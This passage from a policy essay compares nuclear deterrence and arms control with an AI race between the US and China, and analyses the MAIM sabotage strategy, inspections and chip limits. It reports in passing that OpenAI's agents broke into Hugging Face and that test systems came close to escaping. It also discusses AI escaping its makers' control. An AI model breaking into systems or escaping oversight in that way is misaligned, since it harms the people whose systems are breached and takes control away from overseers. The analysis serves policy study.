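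Still, a company can delay one model and keep developing AI faster than it thinks wise. Amodei wrote that building AI too fast is reckless and that the industry, including Anthropic, must slow down. If he meant it, competition had already pushed Anthropic to move faster than it would have chosen.

### Incidents, customers and courts

Accidents can also make people more careful. After B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air. By then, seven years after Goldsboro, missiles had made the flights less necessary, so the United States gave up less for the extra safety than it would have in 1961.

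The AI companies reacted faster to the Hugging Face attack. Within two months Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI had said it would do the same. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September six companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and its terms are summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

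Competition might reward safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect among customers and calls it a "race to the top". If he is right, *Racing to the Precipice* exaggerates the danger, because a careful company would fall behind less than it does in the paper's model.

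Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that rivals therefore copy Anthropic's speed along with its precautions, and that even the best precautions are still woefully inadequate. Customers can do little to correct this, because they notice when an AI product is unreliable but rarely learn how close a system came to escaping during a test. Airlines have a stronger reason to be careful because the public hears about crashes.

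Courts could punish a company whose AI did serious damage. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia said the civil and criminal liability would be "incredible", though he does not see fears about AI as a reason for regulation. Amodei and Mowshowitz want to keep liability but agree that it cannot ensure safety on its own. A company can pay no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is likely to do more to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face than to prevent a permanent loss of control.

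## Whether deterrence carries over from nuclear weapons to AI

A government deters a rival by convincing it that the harm from some action would outweigh the benefit. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) give nuclear deterrence much of the credit for keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of a total war. Whichever country attacked first could expect the other to destroy it in return.

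Nuclear deterrence depended on particular facts about missiles and submarines, and few of them apply to AI. That is a reason to doubt that threats could also keep the United States and China from racing to superintelligence, as some people hope.

### How mutual assured destruction works

Suppose the Soviet Union had fired its missiles at the United States in 1975. American satellites and radars would have detected them within minutes, and their flight paths would have shown where they came from. The missiles would have destroyed many American weapons but missed the submarines at sea, which could then have destroyed Soviet cities. Soviet leaders knew this, so they had a strong reason not to attack.

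In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney add two less obvious conditions for nuclear deterrence. The forbidden act was unmistakable, because a superpower could own nuclear weapons but not fire them at its rival. The weapons were also inert, so a country could keep them for decades without much fear that they would launch on their own.

The bomb alone did not produce this stability. In the 1950s both countries relied mainly on bombers at a limited number of airfields, and their early missiles stood above ground and were slow to fuel. A surprise attack might have destroyed most of these weapons, so in a crisis each government had a reason to strike first. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps describes 1945 to 1962 as a time of deep uncertainty that led to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

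Submarines and underground silos gradually weakened the reason to strike first. The United States sent its first missile submarine on patrol in 1960, but it took the Soviet Union until later in the decade to be able to count on enough of its own weapons surviving an attack. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit their missile defences, because a country with good defences could have attacked without fearing retaliation.

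Even then the arrangement was imperfect. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, notes that both countries explored weapons suited to a first strike, although their senior leaders always recognised that a large nuclear attack would be futile.

### What punishment could deter

A threat of punishment works best on someone who expects to be identified, and a government planning an attack with AI might not expect to be. Wildeford and Delaney point out that an AI system could imitate another country's methods, or attack through a swarm with no obvious operator. In July 2026, even OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

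A threat cannot deter an accident, because nobody decides to have one. An AI system that had escaped its developers' control would have no cities to lose, and it might not care whether its developers lost theirs. According to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, nuclear security requires controlling people, whereas AI safety also requires controlling a system that might outwit its makers. A threat could still deter a government from starting a dangerous project, just as fines deter speeding.

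The Lowy Institute's *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026) calls it a "comforting delusion" that deterrence will save us. It makes a popular version of Tan's argument about the "suicide region", in which fear of shared ruin would not stop either country from rushing an unsafe system into use. The reason it gives is that AGI would offer the winner supremacy, whereas nuclear war offered no prize worth having.

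This is a good reason not to rely on fear of catastrophe alone, but it doesn't rule out every kind of deterrence. The article gives each government only two choices, to deploy first or to let its rival do so. A government that could wreck its rival's system before the system was ready would have a third choice.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a deterrence strategy called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They predicted that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They expected other states to sabotage the project before it was finished, and fear of sabotage to discourage anyone from trying.

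The sabotage would escalate in steps:

1. Covert sabotage, for example by quietly degrading a training run.
2. Open cyberattacks.
3. Physical attacks on data centres and other AI infrastructure.
4. Wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI.

Starting with milder measures gives the rival a chance to back down before anyone fires a missile. The main trigger for these measures would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help. For example, thousands of AI systems might design their own successors.

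MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that AI projects are already easy to sabotage, because they depend on huge data centres and fragile supply chains, and most laboratories have lax security. They want governments to preserve this vulnerability and make it safer. Rivals would discuss what would provoke an attack, accept inspections, and avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that others would see it as a bid for dominance.

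| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Retaliation follows an attack | Sabotage comes before the rival succeeds |
| **Trigger** | A nuclear strike | A bid for superintelligence, especially through automated AI research |
| **Visibility** | Satellites and radars detect the missiles | Spies or inspectors must judge what an AI project can do |
| **What is destroyed** | The attacker's cities | The AI project, then other things if the conflict escalates |

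Hendrycks and Khoja object that critics judge MAIM by the standards of MAD. A saboteur does not need weapons that can survive a first strike. Sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who the saboteur is, because a project is less attractive if somebody will probably wreck it.

The two threats do work differently, but the difference counts against MAIM. Mazarr, a RAND researcher, argues that MAIM works only if each side is ready to strike first, whereas MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by doing so. MAIM's steps of escalation are also supposed to warn the rival, and anonymous sabotage would undermine that warning. If a training run were mysteriously ruined, American engineers might not know that China had done it or what China wanted them to stop.

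### Unclear lines and hidden projects

A state that threatens sabotage must be able to tell when its rival has gone too far. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that automated research is a poor threshold. AI is taking over research gradually, so a country could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. It might also automate research without trying to, since a model that is better at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too. Once research was fully automated, a rival might have very little time to respond.

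Events since then support MIRI's view. According to Anthropic's chief executive, AI was already speeding up AI research by September 2026. There was no clear day on which a rival should have objected.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections leave months or years between full automation and superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. It is unclear what a Russian pilot would have to do before NATO opened fire, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never fire.

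Vague threats work in these cases because the rival only has to refrain from something unusual. A Russian pilot gives up nothing by staying out of Polish airspace, but an American AI company would have to stop improving a product it sells, and it would want to know exactly how much improvement was allowed.

Even a precise line does little good if nobody can see a rival crossing it. The Modern War Institute essay describes how the United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, when weather aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive dust from the explosion. Some senior American officials still refused to believe that their monopoly had ended until they saw further evidence. A superintelligence would leave no such trace, and experts might argue for months about whether a system qualified as one.

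Data centres are visible, and Hendrycks and Khoja think the largest give off too much heat to bury easily. But satellite pictures cannot show what the models inside can do. Even developers struggle to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and they often make a model more capable after its main training. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country might eventually spread its training across many smaller sites.

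Inspections would help. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that states could demand them by threatening sabotage, but MIRI calls this circular because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity it cannot see, and it could see that activity only after the threat had secured inspections.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. This would amount to a halt backed by threats. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed one in 2023, when he wrote that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. An earlier line is easier for outsiders to monitor but harder to defend, because a government would have to threaten war over buildings that also serve hospitals and banks, years before anyone could prove that they were dangerous.

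### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Deterrence theorists distinguish between punishment, which threatens retaliation even if an action succeeds, and denial, which makes the action likely to fail. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) deters by punishment, but the lower steps of the escalation ladder in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) rely mainly on denial, so they deter only if the sabotage is likely to work.

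MIRI doubts that sabotage would be effective. Developers monitor training closely and can restore the last good copy if someone corrupts a run. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips would be harder to destroy this way because different companies own them and the machines vary. Operators could also switch off the power once they noticed an attack.

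In exercises that simulate a race to superintelligence, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotage each other. MIRI's essay reports no case in which this stopped AI development, even when the players resorted to missiles. In the simplest version of Root's game model, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. If the exercises and the model are a fair guide, the likely result is a slower race with constant sabotage, in which neither side deters the other.

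Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a simpler problem. A country loses its project whether it gives in to the threat of sabotage or ignores it, so it might as well try. If a government values success at 20 times the cost of the attempt, sabotage would have to push the chance of success below 5 per cent to make the attempt unattractive.

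A country that stopped short of automated research could keep its data centres and go on selling AI services, which it could not do if the data centres had burned down. The threat therefore has some force, though mainly at the higher steps of escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined rival. Protecting a project against attack takes money and time that could have gone into research. A country that ignored every warning would also reveal how aggressive its intentions were. Delaney suggests that China could claim to have hidden malicious code in American models, whether or not it had. American commanders might then hesitate to trust their own AI in a war.

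These benefits are respectable but much smaller than those of MAD. If sabotage only delayed a project, a state that truly feared domination would have to threaten something worse than sabotage, and MIRI considers such threats far more dangerous than denial.

### Preventive war

A preventive war is an attack on a rival that is not about to attack, launched because the rival will be more dangerous later. After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, some American officers wanted a preventive war to destroy its programme while it was small, but the Truman administration's main strategy paper of 1950 rejected the idea. In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered action against China's nuclear sites and sounded out Moscow, which was not interested. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike in September 1964, a month before China's first test.

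In June 2025, after more than a week of Israeli attacks, American forces struck three of Iran's nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant dug into a mountain. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's programme. The comparison supports their view that states will use force against a technology they fear, and that burying a project does not make it safe. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China had none in 1964 either, and the United States still did not attack, so a great power may be able to deter an attack even before it has the bomb.

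Some Americans are again thinking about striking China. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes a report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, on what the United States could do if China were about to reach AGI first. Stokes would begin with sabotage, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The passages TechRadar quotes call bombing the last and most dangerous option, although the headline makes it sound like his recommendation. TechRadar also reports that Iranian missiles have hit Amazon data centres and disrupted American military systems, so at least one country has attacked data centres when already at war.

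The political scientist Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a bid for decisive advantage would give a rival its strongest reason to attack if the rival believed the bid would work. Even if no AI system could disarm a nuclear power, a government that expected to lose its deterrent might strike while it still had one.

A RAND exercise gives some evidence that beliefs matter in this way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs in which participants advised an American president after learning that China was starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Those who thought that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried most about safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead for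 an understanding with China. But people may be bolder in an exercise than they would be with nuclear war at stake.

There are good reasons to think nuclear powers would hold back from attacking each other's AI projects. A cyberattack severe enough to stop a major project might lead to nuclear war, since the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to such attacks. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other country without using nuclear weapons. The attacking country's leaders would also need extraordinary confidence in their spies. China might prefer to steal the American system or catch up with it, and many influential people there have doubted that today's methods will lead to superintelligence.

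Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, tries to weigh all this by breaking the forecast into three claims:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70 per cent likely).
- If so, Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

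Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will work as its designers expect. The same figures give a 42 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6) that China attacks effectively. In two-fifths of those cases the United States refuses to back down, so there is about a 17 per cent chance of a confrontation in which one nuclear power is attacking another and neither has given way. The inputs are one researcher's guesses, but anyone who thinks MAIM is fairly likely to work should also expect a substantial risk that it will fail in this way.

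Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger comes from racing to superintelligence, and that governments would consider sabotage even if no one had named it MAIM. They are largely right. Talks about what would provoke an attack could prevent some misunderstandings, and building data centres far from cities would mean fewer deaths if an attack came. But Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching for signs that it is time to strike. A policy that makes AI projects easier to attack, and leads both countries to expect attacks, could increase that danger.

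### Speed or restraint

Kreps draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got and assume the worst. Developing AGI quickly, and openly enough for rivals to follow one another's progress, would shorten that period. AGI could then help governments avoid war by simulating crises. A simulation might show a president, for example, that China would take a planned blockade as the start of an invasion. Rivals could keep their own systems but agree on how to test the systems' forecasts.

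Kreps's account of the problem is better than her solution. Uncertainty did make the early Cold War dangerous, but those 17 years came after the bomb had been built. The United States and the Soviet Union became more secure when they had weapons that could survive an attack, and building the first bombs faster would not have given them such weapons. Kreps admits that a country that was open about its progress might lose out to one that was not. In a race, the fastest developers would have the most to hide. She also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, there is less need to shorten the wait and less time to arrange the openness her argument depends on.

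In the same collection, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. Kreps could reply that a slow race would leave the world with many secret, half-finished systems, each with its own ways of failing. That objection is fair if competitors work in secret, but not if they slow down under inspection.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Because neither could rely on a promise alone, he also wants the United States to improve its intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and above all become less vulnerable. It could disperse and protect its data centres, strengthen its power grid and computer networks, and ensure it could retaliate against any attack made possible by superintelligence. He calls this a "Resilient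 Equilibrium". It is close to the strategy of Frelinger and Mueller, who also want the United States to be able to withstand whatever AI brings.

This would restore MAD's most valuable feature, that neither side gains by striking first. Unlike threats against Beijing, it also offers some protection against terrorists and escaped AI systems. But Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, one field at a time, so that no country ever gets far enough ahead to overpower another. If AI research suddenly accelerated, a country that had promised not to interfere might have to choose between breaking its promise and accepting whatever its rival built.

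The two strategies also take opposite approaches to data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want them visible and exposed, because a hidden, well-defended project would look like a bid for dominance. Mazarr wants them dispersed and protected, because exposed ones invite attack. Each has identified a real problem with the other's plan. During the Cold War, submarines let a country protect its weapons without protecting its cities, so it could feel safe from a first strike and still have much to lose. Nobody has found an equivalent for AI, where the data centres a country would want to protect are the same ones its rival fears.

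## How the nuclear powers reached agreements

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it offered to hand them over to an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, and the two countries did not limit their arsenals until 1972. They later destroyed a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Most of their agreements have since expired or broken down.

### The failure of 1946

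In January 1946 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to work out how the world could control atomic energy. Robert Oppenheimer led its expert advisers. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the advisers did not think inspections would be enough. They wanted a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help anyone make a bomb. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no single power would have them all if the arrangement broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end, and the plan gave no date for it to stop making more.

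President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal in June, and Baruch made its terms harder for Moscow to accept. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and the Soviet Union could not use its Security Council veto to block the punishment. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, after which the United States could abandon the process without having given up anything important. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, protested that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted it to give up both before deciding whether to continue.

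The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order a few days later. Every country would renounce atomic weapons and destroy any it had within three months, so in practice the United States would disarm first. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

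Stalin would probably have refused any plan. After Hiroshima, he had committed himself to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors, who might have found targets for a preventive attack. He also had reason to distrust an authority under the United Nations, where America's allies had a majority. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

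Washington's sincerity is harder to judge. The advisers who wrote the March plan apparently believed in it. Truman was interested early in the year but had lost interest by the middle of it, and Baruch preferred no agreement to a compromise. General Groves was saying that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, so many officials saw little urgency. The foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a 1972 House Foreign Affairs Committee study, describes the plan as an "early, serious attempt" at international control. That description fits the work of Oppenheimer and his colleagues better than it fits Baruch's.

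Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would not have saved the Baruch Plan. They have less evidence about Soviet decisions than about American ones, but they are probably right, because even a wholly sincere American offer would have required Stalin to open the Soviet Union to inspectors.

### The agreements that followed

| Agreement | What it limited | How governments checked it |
|---|---|---|
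| Hotline, 1963 | Nothing; it gave leaders a direct link | No check needed |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Instruments outside the other country |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | International inspectors at civil nuclear sites |
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites |
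| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | Satellites |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, exchanges of data and on-site inspections |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 strategic warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers on each side | The same methods |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side | The same methods, with up to 18 inspections a year |

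What governments could verify shaped what they agreed to limit. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1963 test ban treaty, nuclear tests in the atmosphere left traces that other countries could detect from abroad. A small underground test was hard to tell from an earthquake without visiting the site. The United States wanted more visits than the Soviet Union would allow, so the treaty did not ban underground tests, and both countries continued them.

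Satellites could count missile silos and submarines but could not see how many warheads each missile carried. SALT I therefore froze the number of launchers. The United States and the Soviet Union then fitted missiles with several warheads each, and the number of warheads worldwide kept rising until 1986. START I, which included inspections, was the first of these treaties to limit warheads too. Its successor, START II, never took effect.

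The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was a bargain between unequal parties. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they could expect help with civil nuclear power, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue negotiations on ending the arms race. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before testing a bomb.

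### What changed after 1946

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments, and within a year they agreed on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban. But fear alone was not enough to limit their arsenals. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspectors to check it, and the talks failed.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites made SALT I possible after the freeze, a quite similar proposal, had failed. By 1972 the United States could count Soviet launchers from space, so it dropped its demand for inspections, which the Soviet Union had always refused.

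This is only part of the explanation. American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, although their pictures had improved greatly by 1972. A freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union well behind in numbers, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge. By 1972 it had roughly caught up and could agree to limits without remaining inferior. Since both the satellites and the balance of forces had changed, we can't tell from comparing 1964 with 1972 which mattered more.

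Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, also link arms control to the loss of the American advantage. They say the United States and the Soviet Union turned to treaties after larger warheads and better defences made deterrence less stable. But parity seems to matter mainly for agreements about the size of arsenals. In 1963 the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and both could give up atmospheric testing without changing that ratio.

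Ideas about arms control had also changed. In 1946 governments had discussed giving up the bomb altogether. Around 1960 Thomas Schelling and others in a joint Harvard–MIT seminar worked out a more modest aim, which was to limit the weapons that made a surprise attack tempting. Both sides could gain from this while remaining enemies and keeping nuclear weapons. Several members of the seminar later went into government.

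It is hard to know how much these ideas contributed. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) gives a less idealistic account, in which successful treaties served several purposes at once. Supporters of the ABM Treaty advanced disarmament, stability and national advantage together. If so, the two governments needed only a treaty that each could defend at home for its own reasons, not a common theory of arms control.

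### Why inspection is so hard

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should usually be able to find a deal that leaves both better off. Coe and Vaynman argue that a country could remove the fear of cheating, which is often blamed for the lack of deals, by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. They say it refuses because the inspectors would also learn things that could help in a war, such as where its weapons are and how badly its army maintains them.

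An agreement therefore needs inspections that make cheating risky enough to deter it. The inspections must also reveal so little else that the inspecting country would rather keep the agreement than use what it learns to attack or arm itself more effectively.

The first requirement can be put as a formula. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future gains, cheating does not pay if

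[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)]*S* ≥ *pG* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that secret work produces the weapon in a given period, and *d* is the chance that, if the work has not yet succeeded, the other side detects it. *S* is how much better off the country is under the agreement than it would be after punishment for cheating. *G* is how much better off it would be with the new weapon than after punishment, and *k* is the cost of the secret work. The table sets *S* at 20 and *k* at 2.

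| | *p* | *G* | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to build | 5% | 100 | 11% |
| Quicker to build | 10% | 100 | 33% |
| Quicker to build and more powerful | 10% | 200 | 89% |

Suppose a country cannot safely admit inspectors who would have more than a 20 per cent chance of catching it cheating. It can still agree to limit the slow weapon, but not the other two.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit this pattern. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. This let the great powers limit battleships without inspectors. They never managed to limit aircraft, because factories could switch quickly from civil planes to bombers. Inspectors might have solved that problem, but Britain did not want them to discover how few military supplies it had. Katzke and Futerman rely on the same distinction when they argue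 that governments could verify a ban on superintelligence projects.

### Missile factories and presidential palaces

The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can satisfy both requirements. The missiles it covered were carried on mobile launchers that could move at night, so satellites were not enough to monitor them. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials came to realise that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own secret factories either. They nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect even a Kellogg's cereal plant. The CIA recommended no on-site inspections.

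The hardest case was a Soviet factory that made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages. An inspector who opened every canister would have learned the secrets of a legal weapon. American engineers instead designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could tell the missiles apart by measuring the second stage through the canister. Fujimoto and Benz describe a different device, which distinguished the missiles by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

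The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring of one factory in each country and short-notice inspections of other sites. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they accepted this because the inspections made cheating risky enough.

The political leaders around Mikhail Gorbachev had also changed their minds about the risk, concluding that inspections would embarrass the generals without weakening the country. In 1986 the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of Soviet divisions, but they overruled him. Coe and Vaynman count this as a new estimate of the risk, but it also depended on who was in charge, since a more suspicious leader might have rejected the same scanner.

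In Iraq in the 1990s, inspections thorough enough to verify disarmament could also endanger Saddam Hussein. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that he had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He had suspended the programmes by 1996. But the office that had hidden them was also responsible for his personal security, and he lived in the palaces large enough to conceal weapons work. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was helping his opponents plot against him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was still hiding something, and the United States invaded in 2003.

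Coe and Vaynman think the United States and Iraq would have avoided the war if inspections had not threatened Saddam's safety. This is doubtful, because the United States was already trying to overthrow him and might have continued even with proof that he had disarmed. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the more general point that both sides must first be open to a deal. Better inspections do little to produce an agreement when one government would rather defeat its rival.

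### Cheating and decay

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the same year as SALT I. The convention banned germ weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet government then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

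President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, and the United States had destroyed its stocks. Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were continuing in secret, an error much like the missile gap. Inspections might have corrected this error, but inspectors would have needed extensive access because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory. According to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite, the United States opposed stronger inspections in 1991, even after learning of the Soviet programme, mainly to protect its own research on defences against biological weapons.

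The Soviet Union also broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983, before it was working, which gave the United States time to respond. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

Governments have also left agreements openly. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, from the INF Treaty in 2019. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* also lists the treaties on observation flights and on conventional forces in Europe as abandoned.

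In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START's inspections and data exchanges. President Vladimir Putin complained that the West was helping Ukraine attack the same bomber bases that American inspectors wanted to visit. The war had made openness more dangerous for Russia, even though the inspection methods were no worse than before.

New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, Russia says it offered to keep the limits on warheads for another year if the United States did the same, and received no reply. Washington wants China in any new agreement, and Moscow wants to take British and French weapons into account. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) links China's reluctance to its much smaller arsenal. China's position resembles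 that of the Soviet Union in 1964, when a freeze would have locked in Soviet inferiority.

The NPT is still in force, but its review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. Perry World House doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three major nuclear powers.

Trump, Xi and Putin have since taken one modest step. On 19 November they met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no limits. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the three countries could begin by warning one another before missile tests, as Russia already does with each of the others. More ambitiously, all three could observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China would be unlikely to exceed even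 if it loaded every launcher it has. For now, a measure like the 1963 hotline seems more likely than another agreement like SALT.

### Conditions for agreement

The nuclear record suggests that rivals can limit a weapon, and keep to the limits, when:

- both governments would rather restrain the competition than try to win it;
- neither has to accept lasting inferiority, if the agreement concerns the size of their arsenals;
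- each can check on the other from a distance, or admit inspectors without revealing much that would help an attacker;
- cheating takes long enough for the other side to notice and respond;
- relations remain good enough for the checks to continue after the signing.

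## Whether the United States and China could agree on AI

When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in 1972, they owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, so a deal between the two covered most of the danger. The United States and China hold a similar position in advanced AI, with more than two-thirds of the computing power it needs by Klyman and Piliero's count. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, counted only the large machines they could identify and found about 75 per cent of the capacity in the United States and 15 per cent in China. President Trump was right to suggest in November 2026, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, that no other country was close to these two.

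The two governments would still need help from others. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korean companies make much of the memory, and factories in Taiwan make most of the chips. An agreement that tracked chips would therefore depend partly on records from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and over which the two countries might go to war.

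If an agreement covered only American and Chinese soil, a company could evade it by renting chips in a third country, such as Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia. Chinese companies have been renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. World Journal's *貝森特：Nvidia晶片Ｈ200賣中國的政策不變* reports that in November the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need permission to send such chips to those four countries.

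An agreement between the United States and China alone would be enough only for a while. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that a chip like Nvidia's H100 does about 400 trillion useful operations a second. Training the model in three months would then take about 32,000 chips, which few organisations outside the two countries could assemble. If better algorithms cut the number of operations needed by two-thirds every year, training an equally capable model in the same time would take about 1,200 chips after three years and 130 after five, a number a university could afford.

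Released models shorten the time further, because anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can continue training it. An agreement could stop companies from releasing new models, but it could not recall the copies already downloaded.

The two governments also disagree about who should take part. In September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, though China was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had told the same gathering a day earlier that the lack of global rules was an "enormous risk", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of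 AI in any form*.

The United States and China could compromise by following the model of the 1963 test ban, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated among themselves and then opened to all other countries. Those other countries would probably want something in return, as they did when they gave up nuclear weapons, and access to advanced models would be the obvious offer.

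### What inspectors could check

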